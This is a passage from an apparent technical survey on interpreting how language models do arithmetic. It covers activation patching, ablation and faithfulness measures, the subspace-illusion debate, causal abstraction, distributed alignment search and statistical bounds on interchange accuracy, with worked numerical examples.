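The attention layers with the largest effect hardly changed between the two settings. This fits the view that attention carries the operands and the late MLPs add the result. The evidence from LLaMA and Goat is narrower because these models split numbers into digits, so the researchers used only single-digit results.

Late MLPs seem to have a particular role in calculation, beyond any role in writing numbers. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with questions the model can answer without calculating, which mention two quantities, such as numbers of animals and of fruits, and ask for one of them. The late MLPs accounted for only 8.7% of the effect in GPT-J. For factual questions, such as which country has Paris as its capital, they accounted for 4.2%, and most of the effect came from early MLPs at the subject's name.

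They also patched single entries of the layer 19 MLP's output vector and compared the 400 most influential entries for each task. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of these entries. Arithmetic shared 22% to 23% with retrieving a number, and about the 9.8% expected by chance with factual questions. The components for retrieval and calculation therefore overlap only partly.

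The results for three operands are less clear. Further training raised the accuracy of Pythia 2.8B to about 40%, and the share of the late MLPs rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. But their share for questions with equal results also rose, from 6.7% to 13.6%, so much of the increase may not be specific to the result. Overall, these experiments identify where the result enters the residual stream, but not how the MLPs compute it.

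### How a small denominator can dominate the effect measure

Nikankin and colleagues use the same measure of a patch's effect as Stolfo and colleagues, with the names of the two results exchanged:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)\right]$$

Here *r* is the correct answer to the prompt, and *r'* is the answer to the prompt the patch comes from. *P* is the probability before the patch and *P*\* the probability after it. The measure increases when the patch makes *r'* more likely or *r* less likely.

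Both terms are relative changes, so a tiny denominator can make one term outweigh everything else. In an invented example, the model first gives 95 a probability of 0.90 and 53 a probability of 0.00001.

| Invented patch | P\*(95) | P\*(53) | Term for 53 | Term for 95 | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages the answer | 0.30 | 0.00002 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hardly changes anything | 0.89 | 0.001 | 99 | 0.01 | 49.5 |
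| Transplants the other answer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 59,999 | 8 | 30,003.5 |

The patch that cuts 95's probability by two thirds scores 1.5, while the patch that barely changes the answer scores 49.5. The score depends just as much on 53's starting probability. If 53 had started at 0.001, the successful transplant would score 303.5 instead of 30,003.5, with the same outcome. An average over many prompts can therefore mainly reflect the few where the other answer started out least likely. The term for 95 can also become very large. A patch that reduces 95's probability to 0.0001 makes this term 8,999, even if it only scrambles the output.

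Taking logarithms reduces the problem. With log(*E* + 1), the scores of 1.5 and 49.5 become 0.92 and 3.92, and their order stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis with differences in log probability and reached the same conclusions. No version of *E* shows how often the model's top answer changes, so that is still worth checking.

The formula also affects the comparison between equal and different results. When *r* and *r'* are the same number, it reduces to

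$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(q + \frac{1}{q}\right) - 1$$

where *q* is *P*\*(*r*)/*P*(*r*). Halving the probability of the answer then gives only 0.25, and no unlikely second answer can inflate the score. Raw effects should thus be smaller for questions with equal results, whatever a component does. The shares in the table above are better evidence, since they compare MLPs within one setting.

### What a faithfulness score leaves out

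Patching one component at a time does not show that the components found are enough for the task. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues replace all other components with their mean activations over arithmetic prompts and calculate

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{empty})}{NL(\text{model}) - NL(\text{empty})}$$

*NL* is the logit of the correct token divided by the largest logit of any token. "Empty" means every component has its mean activation. *NL* is 1 for the full model because the researchers keep only prompts that the model answers correctly.

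Suppose the circuit alone gives 95 a logit of 19 and 94 a logit of 20, and the empty circuit's *NL* is 0.40. The circuit's *NL* is 0.95, so *F* is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. But 94 ranks first and is about 2.7 times as likely as 95, so the circuit gets the problem wrong.

Subtracting the same number from every logit also changes *NL*, but it does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the number is 10, the circuit's logits become 9 and 10 and its *NL* becomes 0.90, which lowers *F* to 0.83 if the other two values stay the same. Nikankin and colleagues describe *NL* as a proxy for accuracy. Their average faithfulness of 0.96 for the arithmetic circuit therefore does not mean that the circuit answers 96% of the problems correctly. Measuring its accuracy would require counting its correct answers.

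### Activations the model never produces

Ablation or patching may create an activation that no prompt would produce, and the later layers' response may then be weak evidence of how they normally work. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, treats zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction. Mean ablation usually keeps the network closer to its normal activations, but it can fail when the model represents numbers as points on a circle. If the ten possible last digits are spaced evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, where no digit lies.

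Patching part of a circle can be more misleading. With period 10, the digit 0 lies at the coordinates (1, 0) and the digit 2 at about (0.31, 0.95). Copying only the first coordinate of 0 into the representation of 2 gives (1, 0.95), which is outside the circle at an angle of about 44°. The nearest digit by angle is 1, at 36°. If later layers respond to the angle, the model might act as if the last digit were 1, although neither prompt contained it.

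Some unusual activations are harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of intervention methods produce unusual activations, and it distinguishes the harmless cases from pernicious ones. If the later layers sort activations into classes, an unusual activation can lie well inside the right class, or it can cross a boundary that no natural activation crosses. The distance an activation has moved is not enough to tell which happened.

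*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several remedies. Causal scrubbing uses only activations from real prompts. Optimal ablation searches for the replacement value that distorts the network least, and another method trains a model of normal activations to pull altered activations back towards normal. Training a patch to stay close to normal activations reduces the overall distance but does not specifically target the harmful part. The paper also cites evidence that patching estimates include interactions between components, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This is a reason to choose similar prompts. "36 + 59 =" and "36 + 54 =" differ in one digit, while the example Nikankin and colleagues give pairs "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =", which changes the operation and both operands.

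### Backup components

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because some later components are normally inactive but take over when an earlier one fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this effect, citing earlier work by McGrath and others on large language models. For example, if an MLP adds 3 to the logit of 95 and a researcher ablates it, a later component might start adding 2, so the logit falls by only 1.

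Measuring the direct effect with the later components frozen would recover the full 3. Ablating both components together would show that the model needs at least one of them. Kumar and colleagues note that proving a represented quantity necessary would require removing everything that carries it at the same time. This is hard to do for arithmetic, because the last digit of a sum may be present at several layers and in several forms. The model may still use a component in ordinary runs even if ablating it alone has no effect.

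### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Miller and colleagues tested how much a circuit's faithfulness depends on the way researchers measure it. They focused on a circuit that Wang and others had found in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Faithfulness here is the percentage of the model's logit difference between the two names that remains after ablation, which Wang and others had reported as 87%.

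Their method replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages from sentences with three different names, and it did so separately for each token position. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

- Ablating connections between components instead of whole components gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when they kept the token positions separate, even though this version best matches the circuit that Wang and others had proposed.
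- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

Some combinations gave results below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Any of these methods would have seemed reasonable in advance. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made the same set of choices.

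Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives 2/2.05, or about 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

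Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation partly defines the task. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known algorithm rather than trained. At each position it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but patching from another input leaves it unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had appeared to make mistakes on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

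Mean ablation over arithmetic prompts raises the same issue, because the averages probably still indicate that the next token should be a number. A circuit that Nikankin and colleagues find this way explains how the model picks 95 from the possible numbers, but may leave out how it detects that the prompt calls for arithmetic. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the procedure precisely and reporting the worst cases as well as the average result.

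### The subspace illusion

To study a feature such as the last digit, researchers often patch one direction or a small group of directions instead of a whole component. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work even when the model does not normally use the direction. Their demonstration is a network with one input *x*, three hidden values and one output *y*:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

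The output always equals the input, and only the value *h*₃ carries the input to the output. *h*₁ changes with the input but does not affect the output. *h*₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

To patch along a unit vector *v*, we subtract the original activation's component along *v* from the component in the other prompt's run, then add that multiple of *v* to the original activation. The table shows the result when the network receives 1 and the patch comes from a run with 5.

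| Patched direction | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone has no effect, but patching their sum works as well as patching *h*₃. The sum is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the patch raises it by 4, adding 2 to each value. The difference between the runs comes entirely from *h*₁, but the patch puts half of the change into *h*₂, which does affect the output. The patch therefore creates a path from input to output that the network never uses by itself.

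MLPs offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. Changes to the neurons' activity along at least 2,304 dimensions therefore cancel out in the MLP's output and can't affect later layers. Activity in these dimensions can still vary with the prompt, as *h*₁ does.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task with the two names. They used a training method called distributed alignment search to find a single direction that, when patched, makes the model act as if the names had swapped places. They found one such direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, 0% means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and 100% means that on average it removed the model's preference for the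 correct name.

| Patched at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

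For the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part that no later layer can read, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. For the residual stream, where "unread" means unread by three attention heads important to the task, all versions had a strong effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

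One recommendation is to patch in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it. Another is to check which components write to a direction and which read from it, and to compare the patch with one that omits the part that no component reads.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect real facts about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well have a large component in those dimensions.

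Wu and colleagues apply Makelov and colleagues' test to *h*₃, which everyone agrees carries the input in the small network. The output depends on both *h*₂ and *h*₃, with weights 2 and 1. The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patch with the first part alone, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction it should accept.

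This result depends on the length of the patch vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Stretching it to length 1 gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which restores the whole effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that stretching would increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. The test still fails here, because the mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ would also pass. The network has only one output and so only one direction to read, which gives the mixture the same read part after stretching. The test could discriminate better in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

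Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the small network are partly arbitrary, since rotating its hidden space can turn the mixture into the direction that carries the input. For real models, they argue instead from their analysis, which predicts a working direction in almost every MLP between two communicating components. It would be surprising if all these MLPs took part in the task through large effects that happened to cancel.

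The two groups also disagree about how to judge a patch. Wu and colleagues consider a patch that changes 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and report about 85% on a similar measure in their own work on another model. They warn that a ratio of logit differences can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, though the model's behaviour barely changes. But GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on this task is much larger, about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

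Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalled, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer. In the task with the names, however, they tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

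When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in that task, patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, while patching the MLP changed 4%. Both groups therefore conclude that the MLP contributes little, though they disagree about what to call the direction found there. Someone who looked only at the shift in logits could have concluded that the MLP contributes a lot.

### What random subspaces control for

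Replacing any part of an activation might disturb the model, so Kumar and colleagues repeat each intervention with five random subspaces of the same number of dimensions and subtract the average change in the target logit from the change that their chosen subspace produces. For the main quantities in addition and multiplication, such as operands, carries and answer digits, patching the subspace found by the probe raised the logit of the other problem's answer by 1.70 more than patching random subspaces did. For the few directions that hold the fitted shape, such as a helix, the difference was 1.02.

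These results make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the same number of dimensions would have had the same effect, but Kumar and colleagues say that the control does not rule out dormant routes or activations outside the normal range. For example, in the network with three hidden values, patching from 5 into 1 along a random direction raises the output by 4/3 on average, while patching along *h*₃ raises it by 4. Patching along the misleading mixture also raises it by 4, so it exceeds the random average by exactly as much as *h*₃ does.

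Random subspaces are also a weak control in a large model. On average, a random five-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains 5/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so patching it moves the activation only about 3.5% as far as patching the whole vector would. Patching a subspace chosen because activations vary strongly in it moves them much farther, so some of its advantage over random subspaces may come from the size of the change. A stricter control would scale changes in random directions to the same size.

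The way Kumar and colleagues choose their subspaces protects against dormant routes better than the random comparison does. They build each subspace from differences between average activations, for example between problems whose answers end in 5 and problems whose answers end in 3. A direction like *h*₂, which is the same for every prompt, adds nothing to these differences, so it is not in the subspace. They also intervene in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

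An effect larger than the random baseline does not show which quantity is responsible. Changing a shape clearly affected the output in 41% of the cases where Kumar and colleagues judged that the shape belonged to the tested quantity, and in 42% of the cases where it came from a related one.

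## When a model counts as carrying out an algorithm

A patch can change the answer for many reasons, so to support the claim that a subspace holds the carry, a researcher has to predict which number the model will give after the patch. The researcher can get this prediction by working through the algorithm by hand with one intermediate value changed. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for an algorithm and a network to agree under such changes.

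In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Column addition has variables for the operands' digits, the carry and the digits of the sum. A network's variables are its activations. An alignment pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network, and a function τ translates the values of that part into values of the variable. The algorithm *A* is an abstraction of the network *N* if, for every input *x* and every way of setting an aligned part *I* to a value *i*,

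$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we make the corresponding change in the algorithm and run that. The two results have to be the same.

Researchers can't try every possible value, so they mostly use values that occur on other inputs. In an interchange intervention, they replace the value of the aligned part of the network with its value from a second prompt, and make the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

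### Which swaps separate two ways of adding

Suppose we take values from a run on 42 + 21, where the carry is 0, and swap them into the run on 36 + 59. The table shows the answer after each swap for column addition and for the method that combines a rough size with an exact last digit.

| Taken from 42 + 21 = 63 | Column addition | Rough size and last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Carry (0) | 85 | no such variable |
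| Last digit (3) | 93 | 93 |
| Rough size (near 62) | no such variable | 65 |
| Whole answer (63) | 63 | 63 |

An answer of 93 after the last-digit swap shows that the network keeps the last digit separate from the rest of the sum, but this result is consistent with both methods. An answer of 85 after swapping the supposed carry is evidence for column addition, and an answer of 65 after swapping the supposed rough size is evidence for the rival method.

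The choice of the second prompt matters just as much. If it is 27 + 48, the carry is 1 again, so column addition still gives 95, but so does a patch that has no effect. If it is 32 + 53 = 85, the carry is 0 and column addition gives 85, but so does a patch that copies the whole answer or only its rough size. A swap is evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that rival explanations, such as the patch doing nothing or copying the answer, lead to a different number.

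Random pairs of problems are a poor test because many have the same carry. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, so the carries differ in only 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of pairs. In the other 50.5%, column addition predicts that patching the carry will change nothing, so a patch that has no effect still matches the prediction.

### Training a subspace to behave like a variable

The part of the network that matches a variable need not be a neuron or a group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden values are

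$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. Swapping the first stored input from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should turn "false" into "true". Swapping the neuron *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". The algorithm seems to fail, but only because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Swapping along that direction gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the sum of 1.88 produces "true".

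Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. In its usual form the patch is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

where *h*ₒ is the activation on the original prompt and *h*_c the activation on the second, or counterfactual, prompt. The matrix *R* has *k* perpendicular columns of length 1, which span the subspace. *R*ᵀ*h* reads an activation's coordinates in that subspace, so the formula replaces the original coordinates with those of the second prompt and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace alone. When *k* is 1, this is the patch along a single direction from the discussion of dormant directions.

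The network's weights stay fixed during the search. For each pair of prompts, the researcher works out the algorithm's answer after the swap, *y*\*, and training adjusts *R* to make that answer more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(o,\,c)} \log p\big(y^{*} \mid o,\; h_o \leftarrow h\big)$$

If *o* is 36 + 59, *c* is 42 + 21 and the variable is the carry, then *y*\* is 85. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token position and the size *k*. The search scores subspaces by whether they produce the right answers, so it can pick one that the network does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed.

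Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They tested three algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The first, which starts by checking each pair separately, reached 100% accuracy in the network's first layer, where guessing gives 50%. An exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% for the same algorithm. The second, which only copies the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step, stayed near 50%. But the third, which starts by checking only the left pair, reached 99% in a wider network.

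Both algorithms can score highly here because they don't contradict each other; the second doesn't specify how the network handles the right pair. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) conclude more generally that matching a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model implements it.

A perfect score may also fail to show where the computation happens. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. They found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100% accuracy. Inside it, they found a smaller subspace that behaved like the identity of one of the words, with up to 98% accuracy. They concluded that the larger subspace stored the identities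 of the two words rather than the relation between them.

The same could happen with addition. A subspace might seem to hold the carry when it actually holds the two units digits, 6 and 9, for a later layer to add. If the same subspace also determined the last digit, swapping in 2 and 1 from 42 + 21 would give 83 instead of 85 and reveal the mistake. If the network worked out the last digit elsewhere, the swap would give 85 even though the network had not yet computed a carry.

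### The search for a carry

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their causal model is column addition, in which the units digits determine the last digit and the carry, and the tens digits plus the carry determine the rest of the answer. In one case, they start from 17 + 25 = 42 and replace the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, so the model should answer 32. They intervened on the residual stream one layer at a time, at the second operand and at the last token, and used only problems that the model solved.

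Half of the pairs were random. The paper says the other half leave the carry unchanged, but this must be a mistake. It also says these pairs always require a new output, and in its example, 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the carry changes from 1 to 0.

The researchers compared distributed alignment search with methods that select features from a ready-made list. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer.

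| What the method swaps | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace trained by alignment search | 65% | 35% |
| Selected single entries of the vector | 58% | 43% |
| Selected principal components | 56% | 44% |
| Selected features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as many rarely active features) | 55% | 44% |
| The whole vector | 45% | 35% |

Mueller and colleagues consider the results for Gemma no better than chance and those for Llama only a faint sign of success. One baseline for comparison is a patch with no effect, which would be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, or roughly 25% overall. Another is a patch that copies the whole answer. It would almost always fail on random pairs, but it would succeed on 17 + 75, because 11 + 71 is 82, which is also the answer column addition gives after the swap. If the other non-random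 pairs resemble this example, copying the answer would score about 50%. Only Llama clearly exceeds both baselines, and about a third of its swaps still fail.

Alignment search did much better when Mueller and colleagues used it to find the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions, reaching 91% in Llama and 93% in Gemma. They suggest that Llama did better than Gemma on the carry because only Llama reads a number as one token. They also offer two explanations for the weak carry results. The models may have no carry variable, which fits the rival account, in which the model combines a rough size with a last digit, or they may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace can isolate. A third possibility is that the carry is spread over several layers or positions, so swapping at one of them changes only part of it.

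An earlier experiment with numbers went better. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version of alignment search that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. It gives each coordinate of the rotated activation a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that coordinate comes from the second prompt. The paper tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, on deciding whether an amount of money lies between two bounds. The search found that the model closely matched an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for each bound.

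For an amount of 5 dollars and bounds of 3 and 8, both variables are true and the answer is "yes". Replacing the first variable with its value from a prompt where the amount is below the lower bound should change the answer to "no". This is good evidence that Alpaca keeps the two comparisons separate, but each swap is a weaker test than in addition. A wrong algorithm often gets a yes-or-no answer right by chance, whereas a patch in the addition task is unlikely to change 95 to exactly 85 by chance.

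### Implementation as a causal relation

Philosophers have long asked what must be true of a physical system, such as a brain, for it to carry out a given computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends agreement under swaps as an answer.

An early view held that a system carries out a computation if its states can be paired with the states of the computation so that each step in one corresponds to a step in the other. Critics replied that such pairings are too easy to find. For example, a network passes through a series of states as it answers 36 + 59, and one could pair those states with the steps of any procedure that ends in 95.

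Geiger, Harding and Icard start from two premises. The first is that a computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, so explaining an answer means finding what made a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened otherwise. The second is that we can also read an algorithm as a causal model, since programmers already reason about what a program would do if a variable had another value. A pairing between system and algorithm should therefore preserve what would happen under interventions as well as what does happen. This requirement of causal abstraction rules out pairings that fit only the states the network actually went through. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanation is causal in this sense.

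The account leaves open which translations between system and algorithm to allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example where this matters. Their circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One unit, *D*₁, is 1 if the first two inputs are equal. Another, *D*₂, works directly from all four inputs and is 1 if the two pairs agree (both equal or both unequal). The output copies *D*₂. If we define a new variable *B*₂ that is 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ have the same value, and describe the circuit using *D*₁ and *B*₂, it looks as if the circuit first checks each pair and then compares the results.

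On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, so *B*₂ is 0, which is correct because the second pair is unequal. If we set *B*₂ to 1, the translation has to change *D*₂ to 1, and the output becomes 1. An algorithm that checks each pair would give the same output, although no unit in this circuit compares the third and fourth inputs on their own. The new description is mathematically correct, but part of the algorithm is now in the translation.

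### The non-linear representation dilemma

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation in alignment search with an arbitrary invertible function φ. The patch applies φ to the activations, swaps some coordinates of the result and then applies the inverse of φ. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes the method in the same general form. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, some φ makes the network match the algorithm on every interchange intervention.

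1. There are at most countably many inputs. This holds for text, because every prompt is a finite string.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certainly true of a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it. This could fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce any token in their vocabulary.
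4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network in the right order. A deep network has room for most reasonable algorithms.
5. The network solves the task.

The carry in 36 + 59 shows how these assumptions work together. Each prompt has its own activation, so φ can assign 36 + 59 a code with two parts, the carry 1 and a label that no other prompt shares. Swapping in a carry of 0 pairs "0" with the label for 36 + 59. No prompt produces this pair, so φ can map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network answer 85. Repeating this for all pairs of prompts yields a perfect match with column addition, but all the information about what a carry does is in φ. The same construction would work for the rival method, or even for an absurd algorithm that gives correct sums.

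Sutter and colleagues trained such functions, because a proof that one exists does not show that anyone could find it. They used a reversible neural network as φ and the earlier task of choosing between two names. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. For Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the trained φ reached 100% accuracy even when the language model had random weights and could not do the task. It also worked on the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, although less well than on their untrained versions. The researchers measured accuracy on examples kept out of φ's training, so it reflects more than memorization of particular prompts.

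Some attempts failed. In the task with two pairs of objects, the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a φ with too little capacity, since the first object seems to be present in the activations.

If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss a variable that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, a successful swap is no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. For example, suppose the network adds the units digits of 36 and 59 and stores the result, 15, along one direction, from which later layers read both the last digit and the carry. Using a linear map to swap in the value from 42 + 21 replaces 15 with 3, which changes the last digit as well as the carry and gives 83. To change only the carry, the patch would have to turn 15 into 5. A non-linear map can learn to do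 that, but the map itself then has to encode how carries and last digits relate, which is what researchers wanted to find in the network.

### Restricting the map

The simplest reply to the dilemma is to keep the map linear. The proof no longer applies, and the experiments support the restriction. With the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. A linear map can also handle numbers represented on a circle, since a circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace that a patch can swap as a whole. But linear maps can still produce spurious matches. Geiger and colleagues ran alignment search on networks with random weights and found that accuracy rose above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 input values. A wide layer offers many random directions,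 and some of them happen to meet the search's objective.

Another reply is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity needed for a good match carries information about the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for explanations in general, which is to choose the least complex one that meets a minimum level of faithfulness. It is hard to decide how much added complexity a better match justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes and proposed control tasks and measures of description length, among other solutions, but Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it.

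The most practical control is probably to run the same search on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If column addition matches the random network as well as it matches the trained one, the match is weak evidence that the model learned column addition in training.

Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. The map it guarantees fits every case, but only by using complete information about the network and all its inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard think implementation is best studied together with generalization and prediction. For addition, a researcher could train the subspace on operands below 50 and test it on larger ones, or train on "36 + 59 =" and test on the same sum in words. A map that had only learned a table of prompts and answers should fail. Held-out examples of the same kind as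 the training examples are not enough, because maps for untrained networks also scored perfectly on them.

### What an interchange accuracy estimates

With 10,000 addition problems there are 100 million ordered pairs of prompts, so researchers test a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the resulting accuracy as an estimate of an average over two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. Each test gets a score *Z* of 0 if the network and the algorithm agree and 1 if they disagree, and the true accuracy is

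$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}[Z]$$

For *n* independent tests, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the measured accuracy differs from *F* by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured 65% would mean a true value between about 61% and 69%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 18,400 pairs.

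The formula assumes that the researcher fixed *n* in advance and checked the result only once. People often watch the accuracy as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes the usual interval too narrow. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at every point in the experiment. The simplest version widens the margin at 1,000 pairs to 9.5 points. A more refined version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to establish the same claim in Asiaee's experiments. Choosing the best of many results also requires a wider margin. For a scan over 32 layers at two token positions, dividing *δ* by 64 raises the fixed-*n* margin at 1,000 pairs from 4.3 to 6.3 points.

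Asiaee tested the method on an image classifier and on GPT-2's circuit for the two names, but not on arithmetic. In the image experiments, the accuracy depended heavily on the choice of interventions. A reduced version of the classifier, with half of the units in one layer, agreed with the full network 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also says that the intervals cover only sampling error, and that a precise estimate can't establish that the algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

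For addition, the equivalent choice is how often the two prompts differ in their carry. Suppose patching a proposed carry subspace gives the right answer on 70% of random pairs. In 50.5% of these pairs the carries are equal, so the answer should stay the same. If the patch gets all of those right, it succeeds on only 39% of the pairs in which the carries differ.

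## Different algorithms behind the same answers: the Clock and the Pizza

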